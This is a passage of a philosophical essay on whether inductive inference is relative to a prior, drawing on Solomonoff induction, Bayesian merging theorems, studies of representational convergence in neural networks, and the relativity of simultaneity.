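Putnam showed in 1963 that for any computer program there is a computable sequence it never learns. So even if we stop looking for the best language, no program can be guaranteed to find the pattern eventually. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions that Putnam thought a formal method like Carnap's inductive logic should satisfy: it should eventually detect every pattern a computer could produce, and a computer should be able to carry it out.

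Laplace's rule of succession, a simple predictor, shows how the conflict arises. After n binary digits, s of which were 1s, it assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being a 1. To defeat it, we always write the digit it makes less probable, or 0 if there is a tie. At the start the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so we write 0. It falls to 1/3, so we write 1. It is then 2/4, so we write 0, and then 2/5, so we write 1. The resulting sequence, 010101 and so on, is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never learns it. A better program would learn that sequence, but the same method would produce another sequence that defeats the better program.

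Solomonoff's prior satisfies the first condition but not the second. Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody can calculate M_U(x) exactly. Leonid Levin, who gave the theory its rigorous form, used a weaker kind of computability, which requires only that a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value, even if nobody can tell how close they are. Some priors that are computable in this weaker sense are universal, and M_U is one of them.

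This only seems to avoid Putnam's argument, because a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the predictions themselves through estimates that never fall. If one could, we could write 1s until its estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor went wrong again and again.

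In practice, anyone using the prior eventually has to stop calculating and accept the current estimate. If a computer could decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No computer can search every possible game of chess, yet good chess programs approximate such a search. Sterkenburg finds little guidance in this ideal, because for any predictor that a computer can run, one can choose a universal computer on which that predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Every such approximation also lacks the universality that made the original attractive. The comparison with chess also seems weak because chess has one set of rules, whereas there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors and the theory gives no reason to approximate one rather than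 another.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity has much to do with the theory's guarantees. Suppose we list all the hypotheses under consideration as ν₁, ν₂ and so on, and give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture ξ predicts with the weighted sum of their probabilities. No term in that sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x). Let a predictor's loss on the data x be L = log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to x. It follows that

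L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The mixture never falls behind any hypothesis on the list by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. The proof requires every weight to be positive, so no computable hypothesis can be left out, but it doesn't require simpler hypotheses to have larger weights. The theorem would still hold if we gave the largest weight to a hypothesis whose shortest program is a million bits long.

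The weights determine how large the bound is. With Solomonoff's weights, a learner finds a simple truth faster than a complicated one. This gives us a reason to favour simple hypotheses only if the truth is likely to be simple in the language we have chosen.

A preference for simplicity excludes very little. As Ebtekar and colleagues observe, we can read any prior as a simplicity bias, because we can always design a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable hypotheses. Every prior over an infinite list of programs also has a weak bias toward short ones. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold, so very long programs must become improbable. But we can still rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order, including the two that Vera and Otto disagree about.

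### Optimality among accessible methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends induction without claiming that the world is simple. Hans Reichenbach had argued that we can't show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. Schurz's related idea, which he calls meta-induction, is that people should rely on each prediction method accessible to them according to its record. Sterkenburg traces the approach to mathematical results of the same kind as the inequality for mixtures. If we start by giving 1,000 forecasters equal weight, our combined forecast will never be more than about ten bits worse than the best of them, since log₂ 1,000 is roughly ten. The bound holds for any number of predictions and any sequence of events, so it doesn't depend on nature being uniform.

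This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the guarantee is only comparative. If all the forecasters do badly, the combined forecast does badly too. The guarantee also doesn't favour green over grue. A forecaster who expects green emeralds and one who expects grue emeralds have the same record until the New Year, so their relative weights stay as we first set them. If these are the only two forecasters and we weighted them equally, we will end up at most one bit behind whichever is right.

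Ebtekar and colleagues apply Schurz's idea of accessibility to programs. How easily someone can obtain information depends on what they already have. Someone with no access to *Hamlet* would need the text itself, perhaps in compressed form, but anyone who has memorized the play or knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*". Ebtekar and colleagues call all the information a reasoner has an information vantage point. Formally, they let the universal computer U consult a string q that contains all this information, such as the files on a computer and a copy of the Web. They define a Solomonoff prior M^q by the lengths of programs that can look things up in q. A forecaster with next year's football results in its code would be inaccessible, because no short program could find those results in q.

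They prove a bound on regret, the amount by which M^q does worse than a rival:

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

Here x is the data that actually arrive, μ_p is a rival predictor with code p, and c depends only on U. The term MI^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information between p and x, which measures how much it would help to have p as well as q when predicting x:

MI^q(p : x) = log₂( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) )

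So a rival can do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks. A second theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to create such information, even if it uses randomness. Someone with only the reasoner's information can therefore design a much better predictor only by luck. However, no computer can calculate M^q exactly.

This helps explain why, in arithmetic modulo 19, f(x) = x seems a better guess than the cubic g, which also fits the three observations. From our vantage point, a short program can settle on f after one observation. We could not have singled out g before seeing all three, because g is defined using them. But creatures whose q included g from the beginning could have reached it as easily as we reach f.

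The proposal therefore mostly accepts relativity. Ebtekar and colleagues say they are no longer looking for an absolute notion of simplicity, and they note that if q is finite, predicting with M^q is just ordinary Solomonoff induction on another universal computer, one with q built in. A vantage point thus still amounts to a choice of language, but the choice is no longer arbitrary, because people do not select their vantage points any more than they select their memories. Each person has a definite language to use, though it differs from person to person. Ebtekar and colleagues would like everyone to agree on a minimal computer U, with each person's preferred languages stored in q. This would keep the constants small, and because it requires only a convention, nobody would have to discover which language is correct.

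Someone who had grown up with "grue" would get the same guarantee as we do. Each of us would predict about as well as possible from where we started, but one of us would still do worse when the New Year came. The theorem covers this case if we treat the other person's vantage point as the rival's code. One vantage point can lead to much better predictions than another only if it contains information about x that the other lacks. (A lucky guess built into someone's language would count as information here, even if they had no reason to trust it.) Both people are predicting the same string x. Their vantage points affect what they should expect, but not the colour of the emeralds.

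The implications for grains are less clear, because x contains only observations. If the two hypotheses about grains were empirically equivalent, the predictions of M^q would depend only on their combined weight. Vera and Otto could each divide that weight between the hypotheses in any way and still predict equally well.

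## Whether learners with different priors come to agree

Bayesians have a standard reply to worries about the choice of prior, which is that enough evidence "washes out" the priors. If people start with different opinions, see the same data and update by the same rule, their opinions move closer together. This is true for many questions, and mathematicians have proved general theorems about when it happens. If it were true of Vera and Otto's disagreement, more data would bring them to agree. But the theorems concern predictions of observations, and the two physicists may already agree about those.

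### Two estimates of one coin

Suppose Vera and Otto toss a coin many times to estimate p, its chance of landing heads. Each starts with a prior over the values between 0 and 1 that p might have. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of such priors. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After h heads in n tosses, the likelihood is pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a + h, b + n − h). Its mean is the new estimate of p:

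(a + h) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior counts for as much as a + b earlier tosses, a of them heads. Vera starts with Beta(1, 1), which spreads her credence evenly. Otto suspects that the coin is weighted toward heads and starts with Beta(90, 10), as if he had already seen 90 heads in 100 tosses. Suppose the coin now lands heads in three of every ten tosses.

| Heads / tosses | Vera's estimate | Otto's estimate |
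|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 / 10 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 30 / 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 300 / 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.355 |
| 3,000 / 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.306 |

Ten real tosses hardly change Otto's estimate, because he weighs them against a hundred imaginary ones. After 10,000 real tosses, the imaginary ones make up only about 1% of his total.

If Otto had started with the much more concentrated prior Beta(900,000, 100,000), which also has a mean of 0.9, his estimate after 10,000 tosses would still be 0.894. For any number of tosses, some prior of this kind would leave his estimate far from Vera's, so there is no general limit on how long agreement takes. If Otto gave no credence to values of p below one half, his estimate would never fall below one half, however the tosses came out.

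### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a compact statement of it. Let P be Vera's probabilities over endless sequences of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let Q be Otto's. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has probability 0 under Q also has probability 0 under P. In other words, Otto rules out nothing that Vera thinks possible. If this condition holds, then with P-probability 1,

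the largest value of | P(D | x₁…xₜ) − Q(D | x₁…xₜ) |, over all events D, goes to 0 as t grows.

The events D include everything that might happen in the rest of the sequence, so the two people come to agree about the whole future, not just the next observation.

The argument uses the ratio of Otto's probability for the data so far to Vera's. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by Otto's probability for that observation divided by Vera's. If Vera's probabilities are right, the average multiplier is at most 1, because her probabilities cancel in the average. With probability 1, a quantity that is never negative and never expected to rise converges to a limit. Absolute continuity ensures that this limit is not zero. The ratio can converge to a positive number only if the multipliers approach 1, which means that Vera and Otto come to give nearly the same probability to whatever happens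 next.

Absolute continuity applies even to events that no finite amount of data could settle. Suppose Vera is certain that p is 0.3 and Otto is certain that it is 0.4. Both give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, so neither will ever see anything they thought impossible. But Vera is certain that the proportion of heads will approach 0.3 in the long run, and Otto gives that event probability 0. Their opinions never merge, since she always gives the next head a probability of 0.3 and he always gives it 0.4. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. The two Beta priors satisfy it in both directions, meaning that neither gives probability 0 to an event the other thinks possible. Both directions are needed for Vera and Otto each to expect agreement, because the theorem as stated covers only what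 Vera should expect.

"With P-probability 1" means that Vera is certain of agreement, but it doesn't rule out disagreement. A fair coin could land heads for ever, although this has probability 0. According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, describes one forecaster's belief that the two sets of forecasts will converge. Someone with a different prior might not share that belief.

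By the invariance theorem, the priors of two Solomonoff predictors based on different universal computers differ by at most a constant factor, so neither assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Even so, Sterkenburg reports that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The constant limits the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the whole sequence so far, but they can disagree forever about the next symbol if they alternate in which one gives the higher probability to the symbol that occurs.

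Learners who agree can also both be wrong. Vera, whose estimates follow Laplace's rule of succession, would never learn to continue the pattern 010101, and neither would Otto, because the order of the tosses makes no difference under either prior.

### Whether Bayesians are too sure of themselves

In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart explain a related theorem about a single reasoner. For any hypothesis about the endless sequence of data, such as that it contains infinitely many 1s, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to their credence in the hypothesis approaching 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

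In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) regards this as an embarrassment. Suppose a reasoner sees the digits of a binary sequence one at a time and must judge whether they eventually become constant, as in 0110000 and so on. Any finite string could continue either way. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the reasoner's credence in eventual constancy to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. Much as in Putnam's argument, we can choose digits that keep moving such a reasoner's credence to at least one half and then back below it, so the reasoner never settles on the truth. A prior that is not open-minded does no better, because after some data the credence stays on the same side of one half whatever digits follow, which is wrong for some continuations.

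Belot proves that, for an open-minded prior, sequences of this frustrating kind are typical in a sense from topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits. The sequences that do not frustrate the reasoner form a "meagre" set, made by combining a list of sets, each so sparse that it leaves gaps everywhere. Yet the reasoner gives probability 0 to meeting a frustrating sequence. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

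He also describes an older result by the statistician David Freedman about processes with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as counting the calls a switchboard receives in an hour. With some priors, a learner gives positive credence to every neighbourhood of the true chances and still becomes ever more certain of a particular false hypothesis as the data come in. Some priors avoid this failure whatever the truth is, but most priors, again in the topological sense, are not among them.

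One might reply that topological typicality has little to do with probability. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of a fair coin. The proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but the sequences where this happens form a meagre set, which makes them topologically atypical. It would be absurd to call someone irrational for thinking a coin fair. Nielsen and Stewart therefore think the best version of Belot's argument relies only on the claim that a rational person may doubt their own eventual success, a doubt that Bayesianism seems to forbid.

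Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers this version by denying that rationality requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities must equal the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti had objected to the rule with the example of a fair lottery that has one ticket for each whole number, all equally likely to win. The tickets' probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum is infinite if each probability is positive and zero if each is zero, so no one who accepts countable additivity can think the lottery fair. Someone who drops the rule can give each ticket probability 0 and still be sure that some ticket will win. Elga shows that such a person can also give a positive probability to never reaching the truth in a case like Belot's, and Nielsen and Stewart extend his argument.

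This seems a good answer to the charge of arrogance, but it weakens the reply to prior-dependence. If a rational person may doubt that the evidence will lead them to the truth, the theorems no longer show that every rational person should expect to reach it.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, define modesty differently. For them, scientists are modest if their opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes. They use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to explain when this will happen. If shared evidence doesn't bring two people to agree, that may show that one of them has an immodest prior. By this standard, Otto would be immodest if he ruled out every value of p below one half. The test works less well for his doubts about grains, because perhaps no evidence could resolve that dispute, however modest both physicists are.

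### Theories that predict the same data

Suppose two theories T₁ and T₂ are empirically equivalent, so that P(D|T₁) = P(D|T₂) for every possible body of data D. For any D that has a positive probability, the odds form of Bayes' rule then gives

P(T₁|D) / P(T₂|D) = ( P(D|T₁) / P(D|T₂) ) × ( P(T₁) / P(T₂) ) = 1 × ( P(T₁) / P(T₂) ).

The posterior odds equal the prior odds. Since D can contain any number of observations, this remains true after every measurement anyone could make. If the two hypotheses about grains are equivalent in this way, Vera stays at even odds and Otto at a thousand to one against.

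In an example from Belot, someone tosses a coin out of sight and announces the results. The coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. After 67 heads and 33 tails, those odds have grown by a factor of 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, which is enough to outweigh almost any prior. But any series of tosses is as probable with a nickel that favours heads as with a dime that favours heads, so someone who began by thinking the nickel ten times as probable as the dime will still think so after a million tosses.

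This does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers only events in the sequence of observations, and the coin's denomination is not one of them. Nielsen and Stewart similarly note that the theorem about reaching the truth does not hold for hypotheses that even infinitely many observations would not settle. So Vera and Otto could come to agree perfectly about every future measurement and still differ a thousandfold about grains.

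The likelihoods have to be exactly equal. If a type of measurement were even 1.0001 times as probable with grains as without them, about 69,000 independent results of that type would bring Otto to even odds. Given enough time, a laboratory could settle the question using any difference its instruments register, but a small enough difference would take longer than any actual laboratory has.

None of this implies that there is no fact about which theory is true, just as melting down the steel box didn't change which way up its coin had lain. The mathematics is the same for Belot's coin, which someone could look at, so an anti-realist who thinks it matters whether anyone could ever check needs a separate argument.

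### Whether neural networks converge

The theorems describe ideal reasoners, but researchers can also measure how similar real learners with different inductive biases become. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, trained on different tasks and types of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

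A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, which we can treat as the position of a point in space. Two networks use different coordinates, so comparing the numbers directly would be pointless. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to vision models and gave the captions to language models. For each image they found the k = 10 nearest other images, and for its caption the ten nearest other captions. If Sᵢ is the set of neighbours of image i and Tᵢ the set of neighbours of its caption, then

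alignment = the average over i of |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k,

where |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| is the number of image–caption pairs that appear in both sets. A score of 1 means that all the neighbours match. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that between one and two of the ten neighbours matched on average. That is far above chance but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

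Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might come to agree. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which is stronger in larger networks. If all the networks share this bias, they may agree because they started with similar priors, rather than because evidence washed out different ones.

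They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world. It consists of a series of events, and each type of sensor records every event without losing any information. A certain kind of network learns to place two observations close together if they occur near each other in time more often than chance would predict. Its measure of similarity is, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ),

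where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images as for text, and so both networks learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Huh and colleagues did find that longer captions produced higher alignment.

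### How much of the agreement survives testing

Later tests support a weaker form of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures give larger networks higher scores even without real similarity. Networks that represent each input with more numbers can look alike by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and used the similarity that remained as a baseline. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. The networks seem increasingly to agree about which things are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

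Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement goes very deep. With only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbour in two networks because the set contains few other cars. In a larger set, its neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the set does not by itself explain the fall. Alignment between images and text stayed stable only when they scaled the neighbourhood to 1% of the set. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that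 alignment levels off for recent language models when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Better captions restore part of the trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, some of them recent. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its alignment was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. With a set of short machine-written captions, it was only 0.26. Alignment between images and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But their main tests again used 1,024 pairs, so these results do not answer the objection about fine detail.

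Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, because any one caption describes only part of a scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each scene to estimate how much of the disagreement was due to the choice of caption. Correcting for this raised the alignment and changed the ranking of the models. With single captions, a small sentence encoder had higher alignment than every model about 300 times its size. After the correction, it fell behind one family of larger models on a set of video clips.

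The most important objection to realism is that the networks may agree because people supplied their data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes experiments that varied how much training data two models shared while keeping the amount of data, the task and the design fixed. The more data the models shared, the more similar their representations became. Design also matters. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models scored 0.864 for similarity before any training and 0.612 after. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared patterns in the data, not to a common model of reality. But that paper tested only language models, and it is harder to see how design alone could make the neighbours of a photograph match those of its caption.

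Defenders of the hypothesis point to this kind of case. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that models of images and of text directly share very little training data. It also concedes that fully independent data are unattainable for today's large models, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open problem. Even when the two datasets share no files, people chose what to photograph and what to write about, mostly things of roughly human size that interested them.

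### What convergence would show about realism

Networks should become alike whether they recover the world's own structure or absorb the habits of the people who made their data, so their agreement alone does little to favour either explanation. Networks that learned from instruments unlike human senses, with no person selecting the data, would provide a better test.

When a network trained on photographs and another trained on text both group cars together, the simplest explanation is that something outside both networks produced the pattern. People photograph and describe cars partly because there are cars. The agreement is therefore some evidence against the idea that each learner's prior creates a separate world. It is much weaker evidence that "car" is a division in nature itself, since the same grouping would appear if cars merely mattered to the people who made the data.

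*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis from a metaphysical one. On the modest reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On the metaphysical reading, they recover the structure of reality itself, a claim the paper argues is not yet justified. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is also no consensus about what the representations would be converging on.

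The idealized proof supports only the modest reading. Huh and colleagues say its "events" could be states of the world or, equally, labels for observations with no further physical meaning. The networks converge on the same probabilities in either case, so someone who thinks science only predicts observations could accept the whole result. Perfect convergence also wouldn't help Vera and Otto if their hypotheses are empirically equivalent.

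A failure to converge would be just as inconclusive. Koepke and colleagues compare image and text models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a species perceives it. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, so they may sort their surroundings in ways that have little in common. They could still live in the same wood, and a biologist would explain the difference by their senses and needs, together with facts about the wood that are the same for both animals.

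## The step from relative inference to relative facts, and the comparison with reference frames

A relativist could object that the biologist has no direct view of the wood either. She learned about it by inference, so her account of what the tick and the bat share depends on a prior of her own. It is tempting to conclude that no account of the world is simply true. The argument has four premises:

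1. Every belief about how the world fundamentally is results from inference.
2. Every inference is relative to a prior.
3. No prior is privileged.
4. Where no answer to a question is warranted independently of a prior, no answer is true independently of a prior.

If all four hold, no claim about how the world fundamentally is can be true independently of a prior.

Some philosophers think reason alone can discover something about reality and would reject premise 1, but many realists could grant it. The counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems supports premise 2. The overall argument needs premise 3 only in the sense that nobody can single out the right prior by reasoning alone, which Muhlstein's theorems about languages support. Premise 3 would be false if it meant that no prior leads to better predictions than any other, as the example of Vera and Otto's coin showed.

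Premises 1 to 3 imply that an answer to a question about fundamental reality can be justified only relative to a prior. Getting from there to relative facts requires premise 4, which does not follow from the others. Muhlstein accepts premises 2 and 3, yet in his model exactly one sequence of data will arrive, whatever any learner believes.

Realists reply that premise 4 confuses what people can know with what is true. Whether a belief is warranted depends on the believer's evidence and assumptions, but its truth depends on the thing it is about. The coin in the melted box is a counterexample if one accepts that it lay either heads up or tails up.

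Premise 4 also proves too much, because premise 2 covers every inference, including those about the next emerald or the number of chairs in Otto's laboratory. Premise 4 would therefore make those facts relative too. A relativist could restrict it to questions that no possible evidence could settle, but the restricted premise would need support from something like verificationism, which rejects "the intelligibility of states of affairs that we cannot detect" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the claim that there are undetectable grains is unintelligible, however, it is also unintelligible relative to Vera's prior, so the result would be non-factualism about grains rather than relativism. Relativity theory seems to offer the relativist a better model.

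### Two flashes seen by two observers

Suppose two lamps, A and B, are one light-second (about 300,000 kilometres) apart. Vera is at rest relative to them, and by her clocks the lamps flash at the same moment. Otto flies past at 0.6 times the speed of light, in the direction from A to B. By his clocks, B flashes 0.75 seconds before A.

Lipman (2018), in *On the fragmentalist interpretation of special relativity*, explains why such observers disagree. Someone standing in the middle of a space shuttle sends light towards both ends. For this person the shuttle is at rest, so the light travels equally far each way and reaches both ends at the same time. Someone in another shuttle sees the first one moving. Light has the same speed for both observers, but for the second observer the front end is moving away from the light and the back end is moving towards it, so the light reaches the back first.

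The Lorentz transformations give the exact amounts. If two events are separated by a time Δt and a distance Δx in one frame, then in a frame moving at speed v along the line between them the separations are

Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²)

Δx′ = γ(Δx − vΔt)

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For v = 0.6c, γ is 1/√0.64, or 1.25. In seconds and light-seconds c equals 1, and the flashes have Δt = 0 and Δx = 1 for Vera. For Otto, Δt′ is therefore 1.25 × (0 − 0.6), or −0.75, and Δx′ is 1.25. The minus sign means that B comes first. For a third observer who travels the other way at the same speed, A comes first.

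| Observer | Time from A to B (seconds) | Distance (light-seconds) | Time² − distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, at rest relative to the lamps | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Otto, moving from A towards B | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5625 − 1.5625 = −1 |
| Third observer, moving from B towards A | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5625 − 1.5625 = −1 |

The last column is the spacetime interval, (cΔt)² − Δx², which is invariant, meaning it has the same value in every frame. If it is negative, not even light could travel from one flash to the other. A positive interval means that a signal slower than light could connect the two flashes, and all observers agree about which came first.

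On the standard interpretation of relativity, the question of which of the two flashes came first, or whether they were simultaneous, has an answer only relative to a frame. Before Einstein, almost anyone would have said it had an answer independent of any frame, even if nobody could find it out. A relativist about priors proposes that "Are there grains?" likewise has an answer only relative to a prior.

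### Why physicists gave up absolute rest

This comparison would help premise 4 most if physicists had rejected absolute simultaneity simply because nobody could detect it. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory in which absolute simultaneity existed undetected. In his theory, light travels through a stationary medium, the ether, and only clocks at rest in the ether show the true time. Bodies moving through the ether contract along their direction of motion, and moving clocks run slow.

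Suppose Vera is at rest in the ether. By Lorentz's theory, Otto's measuring rods shrink to 0.8 of their length, so he measures the distance between the flashes as 1.25 light-seconds. He sets his distant clocks by light signals, wrongly assuming that the signals take equally long in both directions. As a result, the clock passing B when the lamps flash is 0.75 seconds behind the one passing A. He gets exactly the figures Einstein's theory predicts, but he is wrong about the flashes and Vera is right. If Otto were at rest in the ether instead, he would be right and Vera wrong, and they could not find out by any experiment which was the case.

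Lorentz believed in this undetectable state of rest until he died in 1928. According to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026), the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that physicists who adopted the new conventions did so only for convenience. The paper also notes that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories make identical predictions, so the historical arguments for preferring Einstein's relied on things like economy and explanatory power.

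The explanatory argument concerns a coincidence. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity, magnetism and light, keep their form under the Lorentz transformations. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* describes how Lorentz in effect had to assume that the laws governing matter do too, in order to explain why every attempt to detect the earth's motion through the ether had failed. His picture of space and time gave no reason why they should. For Einstein, both kinds of law share this feature because it belongs to space and time themselves. *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025) quotes the historian Michel Janssen as saying that Einstein found a common cause for what had been "unexplained coincidences".

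Hofweber and Lange (2016), in *Fine's Fragmentalist Interpretation of Special Relativity*, point out that absolute speed is logically compatible with relativity but could play no part in the laws of nature. They call it surplus structure and think we are justified in believing that it does not exist. The case against absolute speed was partly that it couldn't be detected, but also that it played no part in the laws and that a better explanation was available. The coin in the melted box differs on the last two points. Coins that land have to lie one way up, and nobody has a better theory of coins on which they don't.

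Vera and Otto, the physicists who disagree about grains, are more like Lorentz and Einstein than like two observers in relative motion. Lorentz and Einstein had the same data, and their theories made the same predictions, but they disagreed about the reality behind them. A relativist who applies premise 4 here has to say that absolute rest exists relative to Lorentz's prior but not relative to Einstein's. But then the relativity of simultaneity, which was supposed to be the model for relative facts, holds only relative to Einstein's prior. Physicists who accept Einstein's theory usually make the stronger claim that Lorentz was mistaken.

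Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, thinks that empirical evidence can decide between the two theories even though their predictions agree, and that considerations like economy aren't enough for a fully objective choice. On the strict Bayesian definition of empirical equivalence, this evidence would have to be more probable under one theory than the other, given the rest of physics. If such evidence exists, the choice depends less on the prior than it first seemed. But this wouldn't help premise 4 either, because the evidence would count against absolute rest in the ordinary way.

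### What takes the place of the old claim

Philosophers have used the comparison with physics most often in ethics. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman treats moral relativism as primarily a claim about the world and only secondarily about language. On his view, an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, just as distant events are simultaneous only relative to a reference frame. *Moral Relativism* argues that although there is no absolute motion, "we can make do with relative motion and rest", and that we can likewise make do with relative right and wrong.

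Harman counts people's ordinary judgments about motion as true if they correctly describe motion relative to some salient background, even if the speakers don't realize it. Boghossian disagrees in *What is Relativism?*, comparing these judgments to our ancestors' remarks about the soul leaving the body at death. He argues that it would be absurd to make those remarks true by taking them to be about the loss of consciousness, because our ancestors meant that a non-physical substance departed. He thinks it is better to say that they were wrong about souls, and wrong about motion too, in an understandable way.

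In his own analysis of the discovery that motion is relative, "the Earth moves" attributes to the Earth a property that involves no relation to anything else. Nothing has that property, so the sentence is untrue. The nearest truths have the form "the Earth moves relative to frame F", and people should assert those instead. No frame is more correct than any other for determining the facts about motion. Without this last claim, someone could accept the rest and still insist that the centre of the Earth is the only correct frame.

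Discovering that something is relative must also differ from discovering that it does not exist. Chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen discovered that phlogiston does not exist, not that it was really oxygen. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian suggests that simultaneity relative to a frame still counts as simultaneity because it plays much the same explanatory role as the absolute relation people had believed in.

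Boghossian thinks this model fails for ethics because of a difference in logical form. "Moves relative to" names a relation between a body and a frame. He says it doesn't contain the old concept of moving, just as the concept "alternative" doesn't contain the concept "native". But "stealing is wrong relative to moral code M" ordinarily means that M entails that stealing is wrong, so the new claim still contains the old one. If the old claim was untrue, so are the general principles that make up the code, and it's hard to see why anyone should go on accepting them.

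The same difficulty arises for priors. The obvious meaning of "there are grains relative to Otto's prior" is that his prior, updated on the data, gives a certain probability to there being grains. This still contains the claim "there are grains" unchanged. If that claim is false, as "the Earth moves" is on Boghossian's analysis, then a relativist should give it a probability of zero, and Vera and Otto would both have to abandon their credences. If it is instead incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", they have nothing to assign a credence to.

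The replacement also removes their disagreement. Vera and Otto both accept that Otto's prior leads to odds of a hundred to one against grains, and that claim is true whatever anyone's prior is.

A relativist could treat "grainy-relative-to" as a new relation between space and a prior, one that does not contain the claim that space is grainy. But physicists can explain motion relative to a frame as a change of position in that frame. The relativist would have to give a comparable account of how space can be grainy relative to somebody's opinions.

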